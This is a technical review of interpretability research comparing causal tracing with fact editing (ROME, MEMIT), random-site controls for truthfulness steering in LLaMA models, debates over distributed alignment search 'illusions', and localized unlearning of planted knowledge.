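Researchers have compared diagnosis with correction most closely in factual recall, because they can run both on the same fact and score both as changes in probability. They diagnose with causal tracing and correct with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one fact by changing one matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced both methods in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and used tracing to decide where to edit.

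### From a trace to an edit

Causal tracing is activation patching with random noise as the corruption. It starts with a fact the model predicts correctly, such as the location of the Space Needle, and runs the model three times on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle" and the researcher saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors, so the model loses most of its information about the subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
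3. The restoration run has the same noise, but the researcher puts back the clean activation at one layer and one token. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The tracing effect of a site is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring the output of a single MLP block did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. On average, this had the largest effect at the last token of the subject, with the ten layers centered on layer 17, excluding sites just before the answer, where a strong effect is unsurprising. Restoring the MLP outputs there raised the probability from 8.5% to 15.0%, while restoring attention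 outputs at the same token raised it by only 1.6 points.

These averages hide large differences between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best window for each fact separately, the probability rose to 23.6%. Some of that gain is luck, since picking a maximum always inflates the result. But some facts clearly don't follow the average pattern. For the fact about who makes Windows Media Player, for example, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name.

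ROME follows the recipe for weight editing given earlier, with the second matrix of an MLP block as $W$. It reads the key $k_*$ (the vector going into $W$) at the last token of the subject and averages it over several short random texts placed before the name. The search for the value $v_*$ (the output that produces the new answer) includes a penalty if the model changes how it continues "Space Needle is a". The edit is then

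$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*},$$

where $C$ describes which keys are common in ordinary text, estimated from 100,000 samples. The added matrix has rank one because it is a single column times a single row. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*),$$

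so a key gets more of the change the more it resembles $k_*$. If $C$ were the identity matrix and $k_*$ were (1, 0), the key (0.6, 0.8) would get 60% of the change and (0, 1) would get none.

ROME can edit a fact at any layer. Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 of GPT-2 XL because it was roughly the center of the average MLP effect in causal tracing. They conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, not that each fact has its own layer. When they tried ROME at every combination of layer and token, edits generalized best at the last subject token and around layer 18, so tracing and editing agreed on average.

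The edits also did well on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that Meng and colleagues built to test such edits. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, for which the old answer was correct, the old answer was more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

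An earlier result suggested that the best layer to edit depends on the editing method. As a baseline, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of MLP matrix that ROME edits, at a single layer chosen by a small search over 50 facts. They selected layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. ROME usually edits layer 6 in GPT-J.

### The same comparison for 652 separate facts

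Two averages can agree even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact with windows of five MLP layers and took the largest effect at any token as each layer's tracing score. For many facts, the score peaked at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. (MEMIT spreads an edit over several neighboring MLP layers and can store thousands of facts at once.) If facts are easiest to change where tracing finds them, editing at layer 6 should work worse for facts whose scores peak elsewhere.

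Hase and colleagues then edited every fact with ROME at nine different layers, one edit at a time. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}.$$

The correlation between tracing score and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. In regressions, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing score explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. Once the layer is known, the tracing score therefore explains another 0.1 percentage points of the variance.

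The result held in GPT-2 XL, on zsRE (a dataset of questions), and with facts located by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, where a diagnosis ought to be most useful. For those facts, adding the tracing score raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%.

One possible explanation is that the two experiments have different goals. Tracing brings back a true answer on a noisy prompt, while editing inserts a false answer on a clean one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing tasks that resemble tracing in different ways. The table uses their example, a prompt asking which country the Autonomous University of Madrid is in.

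| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer alone | Most that tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (standard editing) | clean | make "Sweden" more likely | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | clean | make the model's answer to the noisy prompt more likely | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | clean | make "Spain" less likely | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | clean | make "Spain" even more likely | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
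| Fact Forcing | noisy | make "Spain" more likely | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

The ranges cover four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning either one or five MLP layers with a limit on how much each weight can change. Editing five layers allows a fairer comparison with tracing, which also restores five at a time, but it made little difference to the results.

The Fact Erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, since deleting a fact would seem to require knowing where it is stored. But Fact Erasure only lowers the probability of one answer, which is a weak form of deletion. Experiments with planted knowledge test removal more directly.

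Fact Forcing comes closest to tracing because it uses the same noisy prompt. Hase and colleagues could rule out the other differences because raising and lowering the probability of the true answer gave similar results, as did aiming for a true or a false answer. On a noisy prompt, both methods have to supply information about the subject that the noise has destroyed, so it makes sense that they agree somewhat better. But the improvement appeared mainly with fine-tuning. With ROME, tracing added only 0.3 points. Fact Forcing also has no practical use, because nobody needs a model to answer questions about a subject hidden by noise.

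### How much a ceiling could explain

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. If almost every edit succeeds, there is very little variation for tracing to predict, so the experiment might not have been able to detect a relationship.

Because of the ceiling, nearly all of the 94.7% must come from the contrast between the last layer, where ROME fails almost completely, and the other eight. The regression on layer has a typical error of 0.073, which together with the 94.7% implies that rewrite scores have an overall standard deviation of about 0.32. If the other eight layers have averages between 0.96 and 1, the differences among them can account for at most about 0.4% of the variance. For ROME's rewrite score, "layer matters far more than tracing" therefore mostly means that the last layer is a poor place to edit.

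The correlation of −0.13 also deserves little weight. An average of 99% doesn't force the correlation to zero, because correlation doesn't depend on scale, but it does mean that a few weak edits can largely determine the result. The negative sign is therefore not good evidence that tracing points away from the right layer.

For ROME, layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in the paraphrase score, tracing 0.1%, and both together 30.3%. Tracing added 2.4 points to layer alone, a small but statistically clear gain. For the neighborhood score, which measures whether similar subjects keep their old answers, layer explained only 1.1% of the variance and both factors together 1.5%. These percentages don't show the direction of the effect, but when Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighborhood scores, facts with stronger tracing effects did slightly worse at most layers.

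zsRE also has more room, since the typical error after accounting for layer was 0.158, about twice as large as on CounterFact. Tracing still didn't help. So the ceiling makes the standard CounterFact test a weak one, but the lack of a useful relationship also shows up where scores vary more.

A bigger problem may be that tracing is unstable for single facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring localization and editing, traced the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris under three wordings. The score peaked at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". Three prompts about one landmark can't show how common this is. But if the score often varies this much, it can't correlate strongly with anything, and Hase and colleagues' result would be evidence against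 causal tracing more than against the idea that individual facts have locations.

### Why edits succeed at other layers

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing provide different information. Tracing shows where the model's activations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows which weights to change to alter the model's answer. They also offer a hypothesis about storage: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

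The way ROME chooses $v_*$ makes this plausible. The optimization can produce any vector that yields the new answer, including one that never occurs in a normal run. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute. Similarly, in the earlier three-component example, setting C to −5 changed the sign although C had played no part in the error.

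It is less clear how interchangeable layers are. Meng and colleagues support their version of the idea by citing a study of BERT, an older language model, as evidence that swapping layers has little effect. Hase and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model, which they say would make their own hypothesis surprising. Both claims could be true if swapping nearby layers is harmless but swapping distant ones is not.

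Tracing was still useful at a coarser level. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better than at other tokens, and to the role of MLP blocks in the early and middle layers. Hase and colleagues credit it with both, but note that the evidence about tokens again consists of averages.

This coarse guidance has held up in newer models. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared left-to-right models such as LLaMA-3-8B with diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several steps. Using tracing, they found the same early-to-middle MLP site at the last subject token in both kinds, and edits worked best at that token. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match exactly, so they chose the layers by trying them.

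It helped more to diagnose a mismatch between how the edit was trained and how the model generates text. Edits in the diffusion models worked for one-word answers but failed more often as answers got longer. The edit had been optimized with all of the answer's words masked, but the model fills them in gradually, so some words are already visible at intermediate steps. Including those intermediate states in the optimization restored much of the lost performance without changing the edit's location.

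The gap between tracing and editing also weakens a common way of confirming a diagnosis, which is to edit the suspected site and check that behavior changes. The edit might have worked at other sites too, as it did for truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*

### Passing the tests without changing the belief

The paraphrases in Hase and colleagues' tests always keep the subject's exact name, and ROME gets its key from that name. If a prompt refers to the subject another way, the vector that reaches the edited matrix may be very different from $k_*$, and then the edit hardly affects the output.

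Suppose someone edits GPT-2 so that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Given a prompt that names the tower, the model writes about it as a Roman landmark. Given a prompt about Rome that doesn't name the tower, it still writes about the Colosseum. An edit can also change the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, but the model still answers "French" when the prompt identifies her by one of her films. Meng and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation, noting that ROME's edits work in one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit.

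On stricter tests, ROME edits in GPT-2 XL that succeed on over 96% of the edited prompts carry over to about half of the prompts that use a synonym and about a quarter of statements that reverse the fact. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) ran ROME on 120 facts about well-known people and things. In GPT-2 XL, it succeeded on 96% of the edited facts and 53% of prompts that used another name for the subject. On two kinds of question that combine the edited fact with another one, it scored 22% and 0%. The results for LLaMA2-7B, in the same order, were 99%, 73%, 20% and 4%.

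Small models are bad at combining facts even without editing, which explains some of the failures. But the model's limits don't fully explain ROME's near-total failure, because the steering method SAKE scored 60% and 35% on the same two kinds of question in GPT-2 XL, despite succeeding on only 45% of the edited facts.

Hase and colleagues showed that causal tracing doesn't predict how well an edit changes answers to prompts that name the subject. But a user who wants to correct a fact also needs the change to reach synonyms, reversals and consequences. The evidence leaves open whether tracing predicts that better, although nothing in their results suggests it does.

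A related dispute concerns *knowledge neurons*, a small set of MLP neurons that supposedly store a fact. The usual method finds them by using gradients to estimate how strongly each neuron affects the right answer. Meng and colleagues tested an editor based on this method in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without any edit.

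The same search also finds neurons for grammar, including one for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron lowers the probability of plural words, but switching off neurons like these reverses at most about 5% of the model's choices between singular and plural. Switching off the plural neuron also lowers the probability of "scattered", which isn't a plural form but tends to occur with plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to store which words occur together more than a grammatical rule, and the neurons found for facts may be similar. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that it may be too rigid to assume each fact has a few fixed neurons. Different wordings of one fact can lead the search to different neurons.

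### Where matters stand in 2026

Developers of editing methods still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) traced 100 facts in each of six models and edited the range of layers with the largest total effect. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, that range was layers 2–7.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* is the closest thing to a replication on newer models. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used an improved version of ROME on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They tried every layer for every fact, recorded the best one, and compared the results with using one fixed layer for a whole dataset. Using the fixed layer lowered rewrite accuracy by at most 2.3 points on zsRE, CounterFact and WikiRecent (a set of recent facts). On WikiBio, which consists of biographical facts, it lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points in two of the three models.

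| Model, WikiBio | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen by causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 89.0% | 82.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 93.0% | 85.4% | 68.2% |

These numbers help explain why tracing individual facts has helped so little. On most datasets, editing every fact at one well-chosen layer would work almost as well as editing each fact at its own best layer. WikiBio is an exception, but there the layer that tracing picked was much worse than the best fixed one. The comparison favors the fixed layer a little, because Datta and colleagues chose it on the same facts they used for scoring. They also have a competing method to promote, which picks layers by gradients. But a gap of 14 to 17 points is too large to be explained by the fixed layer's advantage. In further tests, layers chosen on one set of facts usually worked well on another.

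Datta and colleagues judged layers by rewrite accuracy, so their results, like the earlier ones, don't show whether an edit also changes everything that follows from the new answer. A layer can be ideal for changing the answer to one prompt and still be bad for changing those consequences.

Tracing does better in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which edits a version of Gemma3 that handles both images and text. Layers chosen by tracing beat the last three layers on four of five measures, but three of those differences were under half a point. On the fourth, a stricter test of generalization, the score rose from 70.9 to 75.0. The fifth, a stricter test of side effects, worsened from 19.8 to 17.4. The last layers are also a weak baseline, given how badly ROME did there in GPT-J.

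Cao and colleagues edit the model first and then look for the components that produce the new answer, rather than tracing the original model. They estimate how much each layer's attention and MLP outputs contribute to the log-probability of a word, and compare these contributions before and after a successful edit. Whatever the editing method, most of the support for the new answer came from attention in the middle and late layers, even for ROME, which changes only an MLP matrix. An edit can therefore take effect far from the weights it changes.

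MEGA, a steering method based on this finding, adjusts the output of attention layers and the residual stream. On 120 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, 93% of MEGA's edits carried over to paraphrases, compared with 80% for ROME and 85% for SAKE, which steers only at the last layer. All three methods preserved unrelated facts about equally well.

This is some evidence that a diagnosis made after an edit can improve the next edit. However, the best range in GPT-2 XL was layers 15–40, more than half of the model, so the diagnosis didn't narrow the choice of layers much. On the facts about well-known people and things, the best range was 31–47, which suggests that the ranges were found partly by trial and error. On those facts MEGA only tied with SAKE in GPT-2 XL, and in LLaMA2-7B its average score was lower than ROME's (42% against 50%). MEGA and SAKE also depend on a separate detector to apply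 the edit only to prompts that concern the edited fact. A comparison with randomly chosen ranges of the same width would show how much the diagnosis contributed.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) also edits facts, but for diagnosis. It maps the internal features that lead to an answer, edits the fact, then maps them again and looks for features that changed. In 24 edits, the changed features seemed to represent knowledge connected with the answer and not only its name. This doesn't show whether they would be good places to make a correction.

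Much of the disagreement about where facts are located comes from using "localized" for three different findings. A fact is representationally localized if a probe or similar tool can read it from a few units. It is causally localized if changing the activations of a few units changes whether the model expresses it. It is localized for editing if changing a small set of weights can alter it without damaging much else. Hase and colleagues compared causal localization with localization for editing. The relation between representational localization and localization for editing is the least studied, and nobody seems to have measured all three for the same facts in the same model.

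## Edits at random locations and what a successful edit proves

Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at a diagnosed site doesn't show that the edit had to be made there. Making the same kind of edit at randomly chosen sites tests this directly, and this control overturned what had looked like strong evidence about truthfulness.

### Steering a model toward true answers

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, found that a probe on the activations of LLaMA-7B could recognize true answers far more often than the model gave them, a gap of about 40 points. They tried to close the gap by steering:

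1. Run the model on each question with a true or a false answer attached, and save the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train one probe per head to tell true answers from false ones. Many of the 1,024 probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%.
3. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads, find the direction $u_h$ from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones.
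5. Add this direction to the head's output $o_h$ at every token the model generates:

$$o_h \leftarrow o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h u_h.$$

Here $\sigma_h$ is the normal spread of the activations along $u_h$, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength.

The main score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model can be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" every time. The intervention raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions.

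In LLaMA-7B, steering a few selected heads raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%. Steering every head raised it only to 35.4%, and steering in a random direction only to 31.2%, even with the strength tuned separately each time. These comparisons test whether the direction matters and whether steering only some heads works better than steering all of them. They don't establish that truthfulness is located in the selected heads, because neither shows what steering the same number of other heads would do.

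### The same recipe at random heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch steered Alpaca-7B using the 16 heads with the best probes, then did the same with 16 random sets of 16 heads, at a range of strengths. Steering the heads chosen by probes worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect.

The comparison has a flaw because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the edit. If a head's activations are similar for true and false answers, its probe is inaccurate and the difference between the two averages is mostly noise. Randomly chosen heads therefore tend to get a bad edit, even if they are good places to edit.

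Write $V(s)$ for the best score that any allowed edit can reach at site $s$, and $g(s)$ for how far the recipe falls short of it. The measured advantage of the located heads is then

$$\big[V(\text{located}) - V(\text{random})\big] + \big[g(\text{random}) - g(\text{located})\big].$$

Only the first bracket concerns the sites. The second can produce a large advantage even if all sites are equally good. Removing the second bracket requires searching for the best edit at both kinds of site.

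### From a weight update to an edit at chosen heads

To find the best edit, Wang and Veitch turned the questions into pairs of a truthful answer $y^+$ and an untruthful answer $y^-$, and trained the model to prefer the first. The training method, IPO, minimizes

$$\sum_i \left[\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^- \mid x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2,$$

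where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities before and after training. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5, meaning that the odds in favor of the truthful answer should grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150. Growth beyond the target raises the loss, which discourages needlessly large changes.

The researchers first trained a rank-1 LoRA update to the attention output matrices throughout the model. The updated model's answers were almost perfectly truthful and informative, far better than with steering, and they used this result as the standard for the localized edits.

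The next step was to confine such an update to chosen heads. In each layer, the matrix $W$ converts the outputs of all 32 heads, joined into one long vector $o$, into an addition to the residual stream. A rank-1 update $ba^\top$ changes that addition to

$$(W + ba^\top)\,o = Wo + (a \cdot o)\,b.$$

This amounts to steering with the direction $b$, at a strength $a \cdot o$ that depends on the input. But $b$ is a direction in the residual stream, where the contributions of the heads are already mixed together. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced $b$ with $Wb$:

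$$Wo + (a \cdot o)\,Wb = W\big(o + (a \cdot o)\,b\big).$$

Now $b$ is a change to the head outputs themselves, with one section for each head. To edit only the chosen heads, we set all the other sections to zero.

Suppose two heads each output a single number, with $a = (1, -1)$ and $b = (0, 3)$. If the outputs are (2, 1), the strength is 1 and the edit raises the second output from 1 to 4. If they are (1, 2), the strength is −1 and the edit lowers the second output from 2 to −1. The edit never changes the first head's output, but its strength depends on that output.

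Wang and Veitch restrict $b$ but not $a$, so an edit at a random head can use information from well-probed heads in the same layer. Their experiment shows that many heads are good places to make the change, but not that those heads carry the information needed to decide when to make it. Repeating the experiment with a constant strength, or with $a$ restricted too, would separate the effect of the edit's location from the effect of that information.

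### What the optimized edits showed

At the 16 located heads, the optimized edit worked about as well as training the whole model. Optimized edits at the random sets, which had done so badly before, often worked just as well. Without that comparison, the result at the located heads would have been about the best evidence for localization that an edit could provide.

Sixteen heads might offer enough freedom to produce any behavior, so Wang and Veitch optimized edits at 24 single heads chosen at random. Editing any one of five of these heads worked as well as training the whole model, and none of the five had high probing accuracy. If the 24 heads are typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work as well, but the sample is small and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 430.

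The other 19 heads did not match it, so the location still matters when the edit is this small. But the experiment undermines the use of probe accuracy to choose the location.

With optimized edits, the located heads still did slightly better than random heads on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which checks whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes. The two can differ because a model may give the true answer a higher probability than the false ones while being unlikely to write any of the listed answers. Wang and Veitch caution that this result isn't rigorous evidence for localization either.

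The study covers one 7-billion-parameter model and one behavior. Truthfulness on this test may also be unusually easy to change by editing many different parts of the model, since a general shift toward caution would improve many answers at once. There might be fewer places where an edit could correct a narrower error.

The diagnosis was still useful for the simple recipe. Li and colleagues could find heads and directions with as few as 40 examples, while the optimized edits used 6,560 training pairs. When data is scarce, a good probe may be the best guide to where a mean-difference direction will work.

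### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Why an edit can succeed at a site that the model doesn't normally use is the subject of an older dispute about patching a single direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction $v$, of length 1, so that patching along it has the wanted effect on the output. The patch replaces only the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{target}} + \big(v \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})\big)\,v.$$

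*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how a successful edit can mislead. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. The first value varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third value carries information from the input to the output.

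Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching $h_3$ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), which gives the correct output, 5. Another option is to patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected value with the dormant one. The source and target differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along $v$ is (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This patch uses the input information in the disconnected value to change the dormant value, which affects the output, although the network never uses the two together.

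Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the names task with Mary and John. They trained directions to represent the order of the two names, then patched from prompts with the order reversed. The score is the percentage by which the patch reduces the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, so a score above 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

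| Site | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP block loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation has a small opposite effect. The residual-stream direction passes the same test, where the disconnected part is the part that three later name-copying heads don't read. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider the residual-stream direction faithful to the model's computation, and recommend searching for directions in the residual stream.

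Researchers found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such directions reveal something the MLP has learned.

The argument extends to weight editing. For every patch along one direction of an MLP's activations, a rank-one weight edit has the same effect at the patched token. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues also closely imitated ROME's edits by changing activations along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. A fact edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues found so little connection between tracing and editing. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a fault in the edit, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

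### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, dispute the word "illusion". They test $h_3$, the one direction that correctly explains the tiny network's output, by removing its disconnected part. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into the disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. With the disconnected part removed, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would reject the correct explanation.

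By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Both percentages come from leaving the remaining part shorter than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do when patching in their experiments, both directions keep their full effect. Either way, the test can't identify the honest direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that rotating the hidden values makes the misleading direction play the honest role, but they answer that in a real model such a rotation would mix different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream.

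Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a percentage drop in the logit difference can exaggerate an effect, because a model that goes from 50.5% to 50.25% confidence has lost half its logit difference without any change in behavior. But GPT-2 started with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favor of the right name, and a 46.7% drop in the logit difference lowers them to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial shift even though it is rarely enough to change the answer.

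Their objection to the experiments on facts is more persuasive. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may have learned only to produce one particular answer.

Both sides agree that these patches change the output. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure", meaning that the network contains a pathway even if it does not use it. An unused pathway may still work well for correcting the network's behavior.

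Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a learned patch can join two directions that are both real but unrelated. In Pythia-1b, they trained a patch that uses the gender of a sentence's subject to control whether the verb is singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have. They regard the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case of this problem, and argue that joining unrelated directions is unfaithful even if neither is disconnected from the output. Their patches use a slightly more flexible mapping than standard DAS, which was less successful on the same tasks.

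### Controls for a successful edit

A random-location control should match the edit at the located sites in everything except how the sites were chosen. It should edit the same number of heads, preferably from the same layers, and use the same training data and the same search over strengths. It also needs many random draws, because the number of draws limits how small a p-value a simple ranking can give. If the located sites beat all 16 random sets, the p-value can't be below 1/17, or about 0.06, and a much smaller value requires further assumptions or measurements. With 1,000 draws, the limit is about 0.001.

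To choose where to make a correction, researchers should optimize the edits at both located and random sites, then test them on new inputs and measure collateral damage. Edits at located sites might succeed only as often as those at random sites but break fewer correct answers, in which case the diagnosis would still be useful. Researchers can use the same control when removing knowledge, by comparing the diagnosed region with random ones.

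Testing whether the model uses the edited site at all requires an experiment that doesn't depend on the successful edit, such as ablation. Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to control carrying the one in two-digit addition. Removing it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left accuracy at 99.12%. Other components may have compensated, but the model doesn't depend much on that subspace.

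Editing a located site can have a larger effect than editing a random one. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) identifies attention heads in Qwen3.5-4B, a model that handles images and text, by how strongly they attend to the relevant part of an image. Zeroing the top four reduced accuracy by 13.2 points more than zeroing four random heads from the same layers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes five heads selected for their effect on a copying task. On new prompts, ablating them had an average effect of 0.412 nats (a logarithmic unit), compared with 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random draws matched it. But after subtracting their effect on arithmetic, the remaining 0.139 was within the normal range for random heads. These heads are important, but perhaps not specifically for copying, so a correction there could easily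 damage other abilities.

A second option is to patch the whole activation at the site, which requires no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend comparing every learned direction with this patch. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 4,630 sites across six models where whole-activation patching had no clear positive effect. DAS still produced a significantly larger effect at 4,300 of them, although most of these effects were small.

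This reference is limited too, because comparing effect sizes doesn't reveal which pathway produced the effect. In the tiny network, patching the whole activation gives 5, as does the misleading direction, because the pathway through $h_3$ contributes the same amount.

Tanyel and Ayvaz raise a related concern about safety edits. Training an edit to suppress a harmful behavior rewards any mechanism that suppresses it, including one the model doesn't normally use, so the mechanism that normally produces the behavior may remain intact. They have not tested whether this happens with steering or ablation.

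## Removing knowledge whose storage location is known

When edits at random sites work as well as edits at diagnosed ones, the diagnosis may have been wrong. To rule this out, several groups have planted knowledge in a part of a model that they chose, and then tried to remove it.

Their experiments concern *unlearning*, a type of correction that makes a trained model lose specific information, such as a private phone number. The *forget set* contains examples of what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains examples of what it should keep. Ideally, the model ends up as if it had never seen the forget set. Retraining from scratch without those examples would achieve this but is far too expensive for a large language model.

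One simple method, gradient difference, trains the existing model to minimize

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{retain}} - \gamma\,L_{\text{forget}},$$

where each $L$ is the average loss on the answers in one set, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, training makes the forget answers less likely. Nothing limits how far the forget loss can rise, so training can keep damaging the model after it has forgotten. SimNPO, a newer method, multiplies the push against each forget answer by

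$$w = \frac{2p^{\beta/n}}{1 + p^{\beta/n}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model still gives that answer, $n$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\beta$ is a constant. The weight $w$ is 1 when $p$ is 1 and approaches 0 as the model forgets, so the training slows down by itself. SimNPO simplifies an earlier method called NPO (negative preference optimization), which also compares the model with its original version.

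*Localized unlearning* uses an objective like these but changes only some of the weights. If the unwanted facts are in those weights, this is meant to preserve everything stored elsewhere.

### The planted region against a random one

In MLP blocks, researchers often treat the *value vectors* as the place where facts are stored. The output of a block is a sum

$$M(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i,$$

where the coefficients $m_i$ depend on the input, and the value vectors $v_i$ are the fixed rows of the block's second weight matrix. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, first tested three existing localization methods by how well they choose value vectors. They used TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, with 10% of it as the forget set. They ranked the vectors with each method, applied NPO to the top 10%, and repeated this with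 a random 10%.

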